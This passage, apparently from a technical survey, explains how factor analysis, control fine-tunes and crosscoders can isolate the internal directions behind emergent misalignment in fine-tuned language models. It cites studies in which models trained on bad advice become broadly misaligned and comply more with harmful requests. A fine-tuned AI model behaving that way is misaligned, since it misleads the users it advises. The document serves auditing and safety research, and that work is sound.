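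As the previous section showed, fitting the model to a and b − a makes the problem much smaller. In the example, the leftover in a predicts only 5% of the variance of the leftover in b − a. Using b − 0.9a as the second group would remove this 5%, but every factor that fine-tuning did not change would then keep a tenth of its loading in that group and look like a small change. For this reason, b − a is usually the better choice.

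### What an initial reduction throws away

Reducing each table to its strongest principal components can make the fit computationally feasible, but it can also remove the change due to fine-tuning before the analysis begins. Suppose 300 directions have an average variance of 10 and the other 3,796 each have a variance of 0.05. Keeping the first 300 components preserves 94% of the variance. If fine-tuning adds a variance of 0.009 along one of the weak directions, that direction's variance is still only 0.059, so the reduction discards it entirely.

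*From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* gives an example from mobile networks. Phones near the border between two cells reach both base stations, but much more weakly than phones close to either station. Any method that ranks signals by energy therefore discards the border phones, even though they are the only ones both stations receive. Changes made by fine-tuning can be just as weak relative to the rest of the activations.

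Choosing the components based on the change, b − a, is safer. For the second group, the investigator can keep the main components of b − a. For the base model, reduced-rank regression finds the limited set of directions in a that best predict b − a, so it can keep a weak direction that is used in a new way after fine-tuning. This selection could still miss a behaviour much weaker than the general drift.

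### How weak a change the sample can reveal

Even without any reduction, a new direction has to add enough variance to stand out from chance. Sakuma and Valeau (2026), in *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes*, review the classical result for the simplest case. The data are independent Gaussian samples with equal noise in every direction, and a few directions have extra variance. When the numbers of coordinates and samples are both large, the extra variance is visible only if it exceeds

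noise variance × √(number of coordinates / number of samples).

Suppose the fine-tuned model writes a new direction with size 3 on one token in 1,000 and leaves it at zero on the rest. The direction's variance is 9 × 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.009. With 4,096 coordinates and the noise from the earlier example, the thresholds are as follows.

| Data | Noise variance | Independent tokens | Threshold | Is 0.009 visible? |
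|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0.05 | 100,000 | 0.010 | No |
| b | 0.05 | 1,000,000 | 0.003 | Yes |
| b − a | 0.01 | 100,000 | 0.002 | Yes |

The difference b − a has less noise than b because most of the noise in b also occurs in a and cancels. The direction becomes visible at about 5,100 tokens in b − a, compared with about 126,000 in b.

Below the threshold, the analysis still returns a direction, but the wrong one. With 100,000 tokens, chance alone produces directions in b with a sample variance of up to 0.072, more than the new direction's true variance of 0.059. *Sparse PCA* (2024) notes that below the threshold, the strongest sample component becomes perpendicular to the true direction as the data grow. *Covariance Matrix Estimation for the Cryo-EM Heterogeneity Problem* (2013) points out that the match is still imperfect above the threshold. For b with a million tokens, the standard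 formula gives a cosine of 0.92 between the estimated and true directions, an angle of about 22 degrees.

These figures are only a rough guide, because in real activations the noise differs across directions and the scores aren't Gaussian. A direction that is active on 100 of 100,000 tokens also produces a few very large values, which the factor model ignores because it uses only covariances. Methods that look for rare, large values may therefore find such a direction with fewer tokens.

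#### Why tokens from one document count for less

The formula assumes independent samples, but neighbouring tokens have related activations. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, projected a token's activation onto those of the tokens before it. With a context of 500 tokens, this explained up to 80% of the variance. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that the signal along a dictionary direction persists after the token that activated it.

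In the extreme case, a factor's score is constant within each document, as it might be for a factor that tracks the document's subject. A sample of 100,000 tokens from 200 documents then contains only 200 independent values of that score. If the noise were also constant within each document, the threshold for b would be 0.05 × √(4,096/200), or about 0.23, instead of 0.010.

Real activations lie between this case and full independence. *Nonconvex Statistical Optimization* (2014) studied principal components of sequences in which each sample depends on the one before. Its guarantees resemble those for independent samples, and weaker dependence has the same effect as a larger sample. Five well-spaced tokens from each of 20,000 documents are therefore much more informative than 500 consecutive tokens from each of 200 documents.

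### When a loading counts as zero

To label a factor as shared or specific, the investigator has to decide which loadings are zero. In one simulation, Klami and colleagues used a cut-off of 10 for α, which measures how strongly the prior holds a loading near zero. With that cut-off, the method would treat the direction in the example as absent from both models, because its small loading is spread over so many coordinates that α is about 4,096/0.009, or 455,000. With a million tokens, a loading that is truly zero has an α above 20 million, so a suitable cut-off exists, but it depends on the width of the model, the noise and the number of tokens.

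Comparing the lengths of a factor's two loadings is simpler, but no finite sample can show that the base model's loading is exactly zero. A larger sample may reveal a weak base loading, which would change the factor's label from specific to shared. Reporting how large the base loading could be is therefore more informative than reporting only the label.

### One specific factor need not be one behaviour

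Suppose that fine-tuning added two things, bad advice along the unit vector v₁ and a chatty tone along a perpendicular unit vector v₂. Their scores h₁ and h₂ are independent and normal with variance 1. We can define two new scores, g₁ = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and g₂ = (h₁ − h₂)/√2, and write the same activations as

v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ = [(v₁ + v₂)/√2] g₁ + [(v₁ − v₂)/√2] g₂.

The new scores are also independent and normal with variance 1, so the two descriptions fit any data equally well, as would any other rotation of the scores. The data determine the plane that contains v₁ and v₂, but not the two directions within it. The choice of directions still matters for steering, because steering with the first new loading would change the advice and the tone together.

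When a rotation mixes a shared factor with a specific one, it removes a zero from the loadings, so the prior can distinguish the mixture from the original factors. Here both factors are specific to the fine-tuned model, so every mixture of them has the same zeros. Among these mixtures, the prior favours perpendicular loadings, because they minimise the product of the loadings' lengths. But the directions behind two behaviours may not be perpendicular. If v₁ and v₂ had a cosine of 0.5 and equal strength, the fit would return the directions of their sum and difference, whose cosines with v₁ are 0.87 and 0.5.

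The number of specific factors is therefore not the number of new behaviours. The investigator can go further by using the fact that real scores are often not normally distributed. If bad advice and chattiness each occur on only a few tokens, the investigator can look for the rotation in which most scores are close to zero. Independent component analysis is based on this idea, and sparse dictionaries are trained with a similar preference. Varimax, a popular alternative, favours loadings with a few large entries, which makes little sense in the residual stream because individual coordinates there have no special meaning.

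### What the theorems guarantee

Several theorems give conditions under which a method can recover shared and private factors. Their assumptions differ, but a base model and its fine-tuned version violate some of the assumptions of each theorem.

*From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* presents a theorem that, in linear models without noise, CCA recovers the space of shared scores exactly, though not the individual scores. The theorem requires that no combination of shared and private scores cancels out over the sample, and that each group has at least as many coordinates as factors. The shared and private scores may be correlated, but a private score that occurs in both groups would count as shared.

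Fine-tuned models can easily violate the requirement that factors not outnumber coordinates. If the base model already uses all 4,096 directions and fine-tuning adds a new score along v without changing anything else, the fine-tuned activations contain 4,097 factors in 4,096 coordinates. The new score then overlaps with whatever the base model had along v, so CCA would find only 4,095 perfectly correlated pairs, even without noise.

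*Provable Subspace Identification of Nonlinear Multi-view CCA* (Han, Matthes and Shen, 2026) covers the case where each group starts as a linear mixture of shared Gaussian factors plus private Gaussian noise, and then passes through its own smooth, invertible, non-linear function. Under some further conditions, non-linear CCA recovers the correlated subspaces up to a rotation. With three or more groups, combining pairs of groups isolates what all the groups share. This discards the private variation, so the method does not provide the model-specific factors that an auditor wants.

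This result depends on the private noise, which prevents any function of one group from predicting the other perfectly. Two language models run on the same text have no such noise, so a flexible enough function of a could again predict b completely, and everything would count as shared.

Multi-study models do not need matched rows, but a model with no shared factors can fit the data just as well as one that has them, because each study can have a private copy of the common signal. *Nonlinear multi-study sparse factor analysis* discusses this as "information switching". For linear models, *Spectral decomposition-assisted multi-study factor analysis* (2025) rules it out by requiring the shared loadings and all the specific loadings together to have full rank. This condition determines the loadings up to rotation and limits the total number of factors to the number of coordinates.

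The non-linear version identifies individual factors instead of subspaces, but it requires each factor to have at least two "anchor" coordinates that depend on that factor alone and are the same function of it up to a multiple. This is plausible for genes that belong to a single biological process, but much less so for the residual stream, where a factor can point in any direction and each coordinate usually mixes many factors.

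### A simulation with a known answer

Dhimoila and colleagues tested recovery on artificial pairs of observations with 64 coordinates each. Every observation came from 32 factors, four of them active at a time, and the two members of a pair shared all, eight or none of these factors. They trained a sparse autoencoder for each member of the pair and counted a factor as recovered if a latent had a correlation of at least 0.8 with it. The results below are for eight shared factors, averaged over five runs.

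| Training objective | Variance explained | Private factors recovered | Shared factors recovered by the same latent in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 99.4% | 100% | 2.5% |
| Also match the overall distributions | 95.4% | 100% | 5.0% |
| Also predict each observation from its partner | 84.7% | 98.8% | 97.5% |

The two autoencoders could evidently reconstruct well without their latents corresponding. Training on matched pairs aligned the latents and left the private factors almost intact, but it reduced the explained variance.

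They also used a permutation test to find latents that were related across the pair, shuffling the rows 10,000 times and checking which correlations were larger than shuffling could explain. When no factors were shared, the test produced no false positives for autoencoders trained on matched pairs. But when all the factors were shared and training used reconstruction only, it flagged about 26 of the 32 latents even though they did not represent the same factor in both autoencoders. A significant correlation therefore shows that two latents are related, but not that they represent the same factor.

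The experiment had favourable conditions, with linear mixing, independent private factors, twice as many coordinates as factors, and little noise, none of it shared across the pair. It did not include group factor analysis. The results show that shared and private factors can be separated in principle, but separating them is harder in a fine-tuned model.

### Checks on a fitted model

No single test establishes both the number of factors and their labels, so it makes sense to run several, starting with the cheapest.

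To test specific factors by **held-out prediction**, the analyst sets aside whole documents before fitting. In these documents, the analyst hides half the coordinates of b − a, estimates the scores from a and the visible half, and predicts the hidden half. A specific factor is useful if it improves this prediction. Predicting b from a alone would not test specific factors, and that prediction would keep improving as more shared factors captured the repeated noise. Such a procedure can miscount even under good conditions. Klami and colleagues used cross-validation to choose the complexity of their prior in simulated data, and it found the true value in only somewhat more than half of the data sets. The most common error was a value one too high.

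**Resampling by document.** One can test whether the specific factors are stable by splitting the documents into two halves, fitting the model to each, and comparing the subspaces that the factors span. The test compares subspaces because individual factors may differ between the halves through rotation alone. The cosines of the angles between the subspaces measure their agreement. For two random 20-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space, the largest cosine would be about 0.14. Splitting by token would put parts of the same document in both halves, so one document's peculiarities could look like a stable factor.

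An analyst should fit the model to the same data from at least ten random starting points and keep the solution with the best bound, but also compare it with the other good solutions. If the solutions span the same subspace but divide it into factors differently, the number of factors is uncertain, though the subspace may be reliable. If they disagree about whether a factor is shared, its label is unreliable. Agreement between runs doesn't measure sampling error, because every run uses the same tokens.

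**Shuffled pairing** tests whether a factor supposedly specific to the fine-tuned model is also present in the base model. The test measures how well the base activations predict the factor's scores in held-out documents, then repeats the prediction many times with each document's scores paired with the base activations from a different document of the same length. If the correct pairing predicts clearly better than the shuffled ones, the base model contains at least part of the factor. Moving whole documents preserves the similarity between neighbouring tokens, which would otherwise make chance correlations look significant.

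One way to check the procedure is to compare the base model with itself. This check uses the base model's activations for both groups and adds independent noise to the second copy, with about the same variance as b − a, because the two tables would otherwise be identical. Any factor that comes out specific to the second copy is then a false positive. Adding a known direction to the second copy, for instance with size 3 on one token in 1,000, tests whether the procedure finds a real change. Together, these steps measure false positives and missed changes at the actual width and sample size. There seems to be no published example of this check on language models. Since neither copy has had any further training, the check cannot show how many specific factors would appear after fine-tuning on harmless data.

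## Using control fine-tunes to separate a behaviour from general drift

Suppose the model trained on bad medical advice has several stable factors specific to it. Some may correspond to the bad advice, and others to the format or tone of the training answers, their medical subject, or general drift, which is change that further training causes regardless of its content. A comparison with the base model can't separate these effects, because they all have the same pattern of loadings and, as the previous section showed, one factor may mix several of them.

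We can solve this problem by comparing more models, but not by adding more text. A model fine-tuned from the same base on *correct* answers to the same medical questions should acquire much the same format, subject matter and drift, but not the bad advice. Factors that appear in both fine-tuned models are therefore unlikely to be the trained behaviour.

### Which pattern of loadings marks the behaviour

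An example design has five groups: the base model's activations a, and the change b − a in each of four fine-tuned models, all on the same text. Two of the models learned from the same bad medical advice with different random seeds, which set things like the order of the examples. The third learned from correct medical advice and the fourth from bad financial advice. The table gives the length of each factor's loading in an invented, very tidy case.

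| Factor | Base | Bad medical, seed 1 | Bad medical, seed 2 | Correct medical | Bad financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary content | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| General drift | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Medical subject | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Bad advice on any subject | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bad advice on medicine only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Accident of one training run | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The base column shows whether a signal existed before fine-tuning, and the other columns show what kind of training changes it. If the bad-advice fine-tune reused a signal the base model already had, that signal's base loading would be non-zero but the rest of its row would stay the same.

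With only the first two columns, four factors have the same pattern: drift, the two kinds of bad advice, and the accident. The variance a factor adds is the squared length of its loading, so these four add 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 7 units to the first model. Only 2 of the 7 units come from bad advice, and the largest component would be drift.

The controls also restrict rotation of the factors. Suppose we replace the scores for drift and for bad advice on any subject with their sum and difference, each divided by √2. In the model trained on correct advice, the loadings of length 2 and 0 become two loadings of length 1.41. The rotation removes a zero loading, so with this control the prior favours the original factors. The financial model likewise restricts rotation between the factors for the two kinds of bad advice. This works only because group factor analysis allows any subset of groups to share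 a factor.

Computing b − a for several fine-tuned models subtracts the same a each time, which can make the noise correlate across groups. The effect should be small. If the leftover variation in each fine-tuned model has a correlation of 0.9 with the base model's, and the fine-tuned models are otherwise independent, the leftover variation in any two of the differences has a correlation of only 0.05.

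Real loadings will be less clear-cut. A control may have drifted half as far as the target, or give slightly worse advice than the base model. Comparing the lengths across a row is therefore better than reducing each to zero or non-zero. The text must also cover both medicine and finance, because a factor that never varies in the sample has no loadings to compare.

### How large general drift can be

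The best direct measurement is in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, where Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) studied how training a model towards one trait changes its other traits. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-8B-Base on demonstrations of each of 24 traits, such as self-preservation and honesty. For each fine-tuned model, they averaged the change in layer-31 activations over 50 neutral prompts to get one direction.

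All 276 pairs of the 24 directions had a positive cosine, from 0.09 to 0.84. About 52% of each direction's norm lay along an axis common to all the fine-tunes, calculated as the average of the directions. Some overlap with the average is unavoidable, but if the directions were perpendicular and had equal norms, each would have only 1/√24, or 20%, of its norm along that axis.

They then removed the common axis and looked for traits with opposite directions. An analysis of the models' behaviour had suggested which traits should be opposites, such as caring about humans and acquiring resources. These pairs were no more opposed than random ones (p = 0.68), possibly because neutral prompts give a model little occasion to show either trait. Results at two other layers were consistent, but this experiment used only one base model and an earlier version of the training data.

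These directions are mean differences, so they measure drift in the constant shift, which centring removes. They don't measure how much of the variation between tokens is drift. An investigator therefore needs the controls both as groups in the factor model and to correct the mean of b − a.

Two simple ways to correct the mean for drift are to subtract the control's shift from the target's and to project out the drift axis. If the target's shift contains 2 units of drift and 1 unit of behaviour, and the control's contains only 1 unit of drift, subtraction leaves 1 unit of drift, as much drift as behaviour. Projection removes the drift however large it is, but also removes any part of the behaviour that lies along the axis. A behaviour whose direction has a cosine of 0.5 with the axis would lose a quarter of its squared length.

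Unequal drift is a realistic worry. In their main experiments, Hunter and colleagues also trained three models on data designed to elicit no particular trait, and compared the effects with the average side effect of training on other traits. Qwen3.5-9B's compliance with harmful requests rose by 0.15 on a standardised scale after neutral training and by 0.56 after training on other traits. Its measured care for the user fell by 0.34 and 0.99 respectively.

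Across all three models, the average side effects of training on other traits predicted a new fine-tune's side effects with a rank correlation of 0.58, compared with 0.34 for neutral training. Several fine-tunes on unrelated behaviours may therefore be a better control for drift than one on bland text. Each trait had only one training run per model, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

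Drift can also resemble misalignment. In Qwen3.5-9B, it pointed towards the pretrained model that the chat version was built from, with a correlation of 0.88 across traits, possibly because almost any further training undoes some of the earlier chat training. A model trained on bad medical advice could then refuse fewer harmful requests partly because of the additional training, regardless of whether the advice was bad.

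### What a control has to match

If the target's data differs from the control's in anything besides the behaviour, that difference can produce a factor with the behaviour's pattern. Differences in length are easy to overlook. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. The misalignment largely disappeared within the first 40 examples of the safe phase and didn't return in the second risky phase.

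The safe answers were significantly longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the second risky phase made the model misaligned again, so the apparent cure did not last. In the table above, if both sets of bad advice consisted of short answers and the correct advice of long ones, a factor for short answers would have exactly the same loadings as a factor for "bad advice on any subject".

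The same model should also write both sets of answers. Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ordinary answers from three other models, which were not asked to show any trait. After training on Qwen3-8B's answers, Llama's trait shifts correlated at 0.90 with the trait differences between Qwen3-8B and the original Llama. The correlation was 0.71 for GPT-4.1 mini and 0.38 for Nemotron, the latter no better than chance. So if one model wrote the bad advice and another wrote the correct advice, some of the apparent behaviour could come from the general traits of the model that wrote the answers.

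Neutral data can even move a model towards the behaviour under study. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), each training set contained about 340 short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus, all coming from one of six beliefs about the self: worthless, unlovable, incapable, worthy, lovable or capable. In the test, each of 96 situations had six possible replies, one for each belief, and the model's choice was the reply to which it gave the highest probability per token.

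Three models were also trained on emotionally neutral reactions to the same events. This raised how often they chose "worthy" replies by 14 to 24 percentage points. Training on the worthy reactions raised it by 5 to 17 points more. Without the control, much of the neutral effect would have looked like an effect of the trained belief.

Whether a control fine-tune separates a behaviour from general drift depends on the measurement as much as on the data. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad data from four domains and, separately, on the same amount of harmless data from four domains. The average log probability of a fixed set of misaligned answers, which seems to measure misalignment, rose by 128.2 nats (units of natural logarithm) after the bad data and by 115.2 nats, 90% as much, after the harmless data. But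 when the models wrote their own answers, 26.9% were misaligned after the bad data and 1.0% after the harmless data.

A control may also learn a weak form of the behaviour. Zhang and colleagues suspect that even safe training on a narrow subject can reduce safety more broadly, if the model learns ways of responding that transfer badly to other subjects. Subtracting such a control would remove part of what the investigator wants to find.

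An auditor without the training data must guess what a matched control would be. The constant shift often reveals the subject of the training, so the auditor could train controls on harmless text about that subject, but wouldn't know the length, format or author of the original answers.

### Splitting the weight changes

Control fine-tunes can help isolate a behaviour in weight changes as well as in activations. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (2026) describes a simple version, which trains one model towards a behaviour and another towards its opposite, then subtracts one weight change from the other. This cancels the changes that the two runs share, which should include most of the effects of format and general drift. An investigator can then add the resulting direction in weight space to a model or subtract it.

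Wu and colleagues split the changes further. They trained LoRA adapters and wrote the weight change for each of the six beliefs as

weight change = shared part ± valence part + belief-specific part.

The shared part is common to all six beliefs. The valence part comes from the difference between the average for the three negative beliefs and the average for the three positive ones, so its sign depends on whether the belief is negative or positive. The specific part is what remains. The parts were estimated from two training seeds and removed from adapters trained with a third, so that a quirk of one training run isn't mistaken for an effect of the belief. The control was to remove the specific part of another belief with the same valence.

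The first number in each cell below is the percentage-point rise in how often the model chose the trained belief, measured only on kinds of question that the training didn't include. The second number is the trained belief's share of all choices with the same valence, which would be 33.3% by chance.

| Adapter | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 23.1; 51.1% | 19.4; 50.5% | 17.5; 49.8% |
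| Own specific part removed | 18.1; 44.8% | 13.9; 43.4% | 14.7; 46.5% |
| Another belief's specific part removed | 21.9; 49.9% | 18.6; 49.0% | 17.5; 49.6% |
| Only shared and valence parts kept | 8.9; 33.3% | 6.9; 33.3% | 8.3; 33.3% |

Removing a belief's own part had a larger effect than removing another belief's part in all three models, though the difference was less clear in Gemma. The evidence for the shared and valence parts comes from keeping only those two, which account for between 36% and 47% of the complete adapter's effect. In this condition the second number is 33.3% by construction, because the three beliefs of one valence then have identical weights.

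Removing a belief's own part, as estimated from other seeds, eliminated only 20% to 41% of the amount by which its share exceeded chance. Part of each adapter's specific change therefore probably lies in weights that differ between runs. The changes in activations were far more consistent, with cosines of 0.97 to 0.98 between two seeds. These cosines include any drift the two runs share, but they still suggest that activations are easier to match between runs than weights.

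Nadaf had less success removing misalignment from weights. Nadaf used only the base model to estimate directions that distinguish a reckless speaker from a careful one, then subtracted the corresponding part of the weight change in three misaligned models. This part made up 0.3% of the total change, and removing it did not reduce misalignment. Nadaf's explanation is that directions found in activations do not translate straightforwardly into weights. The weight directions used for the edit overlapped with the misalignment direction only about as much as chance would predict.

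### Misalignment directions that recur across fine-tunes

If fine-tuning on bad advice about different subjects leads to the same broad misalignment, the fine-tuned models may also share an internal direction for it. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested this in Qwen2.5-14B in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*. They defined the misalignment direction as the difference between a misaligned model's average activations over its misaligned answers and over its aligned ones.

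One such direction came from a model trained on bad medical advice with nine small adapters. Removing it from that model's activations reduced misaligned answers from 11.25% to 1%. Removing the same direction from a different model, trained on extreme-sports advice with 336 larger adapters, reduced them from 20.2% to 4.5%. A direction that represented only bad medical advice would be unlikely to affect the second model this much.

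Nadaf measured the similarity of the activation changes in three published models of this kind, trained on medical, financial and sports advice. Removing a component common to all three still left a similarity of 0.90 on an index where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.11 for random adapters matched to the real ones. The random adapters are a better baseline than the theoretical chance level of 0.014, because removing one common component from three models leaves the remainders somewhat correlated even if they have nothing else in common.

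There is also evidence that the models use some of the same attention heads. Haseeb and Tahir ranked the heads of three misaligned models by how strongly each pushes the activation towards the model's misalignment direction. Three of the top five heads were the same in all three models. They then replaced the outputs of these three heads with those from another misaligned model. On a scale where 0 is the effect of the base model's outputs and 1 is the effect of the model's own, the replacements had an average effect of between 0.59 and 1.19 on the preference for misaligned answers.

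They also included a model trained on harmless medical advice as a control. Replacing the outputs of the medical model's top five heads with the base model's barely changed the control's preference (from −0.151 to −0.147). The tests were small, with nine prompts for the exchange and ten for the control, and all the models had the same base. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that removing weights identified from one harmful subject, before training on another, often reduced the resulting misalignment.

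Soligo and colleagues found specialisation as well as convergence. Of the nine adapters in their medical model, two helped distinguish medical from non-medical misaligned answers, and six others helped distinguish misaligned from aligned answers outside medicine. Steering with each group supported this division. The two groups resemble the table's rows for bad advice on medicine only and bad advice on any subject, respectively.

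### Perpendicular directions with similar effects

Soligo and colleagues also used a single rank-1 adapter to make a model misaligned. For each token, the adapter computes one number, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the activation, so that vector is a direction for misalignment. Its cosine with the direction obtained from answers was only 0.04, which means the two are nearly perpendicular, although steering with either one causes misalignment.

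They found evidence for two explanations. One is that the vectors share a small component, and much of the rest of each is irrelevant. Removing the answer-based direction from the adapter's vector reduced misalignment by 30%, even though their cosine was 0.04, so that direction accounts for just 0.16% of the vector's squared length. The other explanation is that later layers turn different inputs into similar results. Steering with each vector separately produced changes in later activations that had a cosine of 0.42 with each other, well above that for random vectors.

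An investigator who fits a separate factor model to each fine-tune and pairs the factors whose loadings have the highest cosines could miss two factors with similar effects, as the 0.04 result shows. This method is also likely to pair unrelated factors, since drift alone can make unrelated fine-tunes look alike. A cosine is more informative next to comparison values, such as the cosine with a matched control and with another seed of the same training. Comparing the models at a later layer may also reveal similarities that are absent where the adapter acts.

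Fitting all the models together avoids part of the problem, because group factor analysis matches factors by their scores, regardless of their directions. But factors with the same scores can have different effects. For example, one model might use a chatty tone on exactly the tokens where another gives bad advice. Exchanging directions or head outputs between models, as in the studies above, tests more directly whether two factors do the same thing.

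### Building the split into training

A developer who controls the training can separate shared from task-specific changes as the model trains. *JIVEAdapter* trains on several tasks at once and writes the weight change for each task as J + I, where J is shared by all tasks and I is specific to one. During training, it removes the output directions of J from each I, so the two parts affect the output in different directions.

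JIVEAdapter performed about as well as other multi-task adapters on language-understanding benchmarks. On one benchmark, it averaged 89.07, against 88.80 and 88.42 for its two competitors. Its shared part, J, also transferred to new tasks. With J frozen and a new individual part, the model averaged 81.82 on tasks left out of the original training. Borrowing the individual part of the most similar earlier task and only rescaling it gave 70.62. Borrowing worked about as well as using a new part (89.33 against 89.36) when the new task was the same kind of problem in another genre of text.

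A developer could apply the same design to bad medical advice, correct medical advice and bad financial advice, in the hope that J would absorb the drift. However, J + I has no part for what only two of the three tasks share, so broad misalignment, which the two kinds of bad advice have in common, would have to go into J or be duplicated in two individual parts. Requiring the parts to write to different directions could also split a behaviour whose natural direction overlaps with the drift. JIVEAdapter's benchmarks measure accuracy, so they do not show whether an individual part contains only one behaviour.

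## Using crosscoders, which learn sparse shared and specific latents

Group factor analysis can handle only a few hundred factors, and it can mix two behaviours that occur in the same set of models. Sparse dictionaries reduce both problems because they have tens of thousands of latents but use only a few for each token, and mixing two latents usually makes the description less sparse. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder, a sparse dictionary that describes two models at once.

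### One code, two decoders

For each token, a crosscoder reads a and b together and computes a single list of latent activations. The activation of latent j is

f_j = max(0, weighted sum of the coordinates of a and b + constant).

The crosscoder then reconstructs both models' activations from this list:

â = Σ f_j p_j + constant

b̂ = Σ f_j q_j + constant.

The vectors p_j and q_j are latent j's decoder vectors for the base and the fine-tuned model. In the factor model, f_j would be a score, and p_j and q_j its two loadings. But f_j is never negative and is zero on most tokens, and there can be far more latents than coordinates in the model's activations. Minder and colleagues used 73,728 latents for Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 coordinates, with about 100 latents active per token.

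The max function also lets a single latent represent a change that depends on two conditions. Suppose x is 1 for the assistant's replies and 0 for other text, and y is 1 for medical text and 0 for other text. Then max(0, x + y − 1) is 1 for the assistant's medical replies and 0 for everything else, whereas a linear factor for the same change had misleading scores.

The original training loss, as given by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, is

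|a − â|² + |b − b̂|² + λ Σ f_j (|p_j| + |q_j|),

averaged over tokens, where |·| is the length of a vector. The last term is an L1 penalty. It makes each latent costly in proportion to how much it contributes, and λ sets the price.

The penalty adds the lengths of each latent's two decoder vectors, which favours latents specific to one model. If the lengths are 1 and 0.1, removing the shorter vector lowers the sum by 0.1. If the penalty instead used the length of the two vectors concatenated, the reduction would be only √1.01 − 1, or about 0.005. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report that this joint version does not produce model-specific latents.

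#### Reading the label

After training, the investigator labels each latent by comparing its decoder lengths. Minder and colleagues use

label = ½ × [(|q| − |p|) / (the larger of |p| and |q|) + 1].

A latent labeled 0 to 0.1 is specific to the base model, one labeled 0.4 to 0.6 is shared, and one labeled 0.9 to 1 is specific to the fine-tuned model. The three latents below are invented examples.

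| Latent | Base decoder p | Fine-tuned decoder q | Lengths | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug names | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 and 2 | 0.5, shared |
| Bad advice | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 and 1 | 1, specific |
| Medical subject | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 and 1.41 | 0.65, neither |

If the activations on a token are 3, 2 and 0, the crosscoder reconstructs a as (6, 0) and b as (6, 2), ignoring the constants. The penalty is λ × (3 × 4 + 2 × 1) = 14λ.

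The latent for medical subjects is the copied score from the section on which changes come out as specific. Fine-tuning made the model also write an old signal along the new direction (0, 1), but this can't be seen from the label. Giving the new direction its own latent would raise the penalty per unit of activation from 2.41 to 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so the L1 penalty favours keeping it inside a latent that looks mostly shared.

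Other studies use slightly different labels. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) divides the length of one model's decoder vector by the sum of both lengths, which gives 0.5, 1 and 0.59 for the three latents. The cut-offs are conventions in every version. Minder and colleagues, for example, count a latent as specific to the fine-tuned model even if its base decoder vector is a fifth as long as its fine-tuned one.

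### How the L1 penalty creates false specific latents

Minder and colleagues identified two ways in which the L1 penalty can produce a base decoder of length zero even when both models have the concept, so a zero does not prove that the base model lacks it.

#### Complete shrinkage

Suppose a concept contributes a vector of length 1 to the fine-tuned activation and a vector of length 0.3, in the same direction, to the base activation. For simplicity, let the latent's activation be 1 whenever the concept occurs. If the base decoder has length x, its part of the loss on those tokens is

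(0.3 − x)² + λx.

This is smallest at x = 0.3 − λ/2, or at zero if that number is negative. With λ = 0.6, the base decoder's length shrinks from 0.3 to zero, and the fine-tuned decoder's from 1 to 0.7. The label is therefore 1 instead of the 0.85 that the true lengths would give. The base model's share of the concept becomes part of the reconstruction error.

Group factor analysis also shrinks loadings, but its prior applies only once, while the evidence for a loading grows with every token. A large sample therefore preserves even a weak base loading. The crosscoder's L1 penalty applies to every token, so more data does not weaken it.

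#### Latent decoupling

Now suppose that the concept is equally strong in both models. A crosscoder can represent it with one shared latent whose two decoder vectors have length 1. It can also use two latents with the same activation f, one that has only a base decoder and one that has only a fine-tuned decoder. The reconstructions are identical, and so are the penalties:

f × (1 + 1) = f × (1 + 0) + f × (0 + 1).

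The loss gives no reason to prefer the shared latent, so the crosscoder may return two false specific ones.

Training favors separate latents for each model more strongly when the models use a shared concept on partly different tokens. For example, both models might use a direction for villains in novels, while only the base model uses it in film reviews and only the fine-tuned model uses it in medical replies. Three latents, one for each case, would be the most informative description. But merging them into one latent per model doesn't increase the L1 penalty and uses one fewer latent. The fine-tuned model's latent would then mix a real change, the use in medical replies, with the old use in novels.

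Group factor analysis cannot make this substitution because its scores are independent. Two specific factors would imply that the models do not vary together along the villain direction, which the data would contradict. In a crosscoder, however, two latents can be active on the same tokens.

### Detecting false labels with latent scaling

To find such latents, Minder and colleagues take a latent that looks specific to the fine-tuned model and measure how much of its contribution is also present in the base model. Their method, latent scaling, finds the multiple β of the latent's contribution that best fits a target vector y over many tokens:

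choose β to minimise Σ |β f q − y|².

The solution is

β = Σ f (q · y) / (|q|² Σ f²),

where the sums run over tokens. They calculate β for each model and divide the base model's value by the fine-tuned model's. A ratio near 0 means the contribution is absent from the base model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally strong in both.

Two choices of the target y reveal the two artefacts. For the *error ratio*, y is a model's activation minus the contributions of all the other latents. In the shrinkage example, y has length 0.3 in the base model and 1 in the fine-tuned one. The fine-tuned decoder has length 0.7, so β is 0.3/0.7 = 0.43 for the base model and 1/0.7 = 1.43 for the fine-tuned one. The ratio of the two is 0.3, which is the true relative strength.

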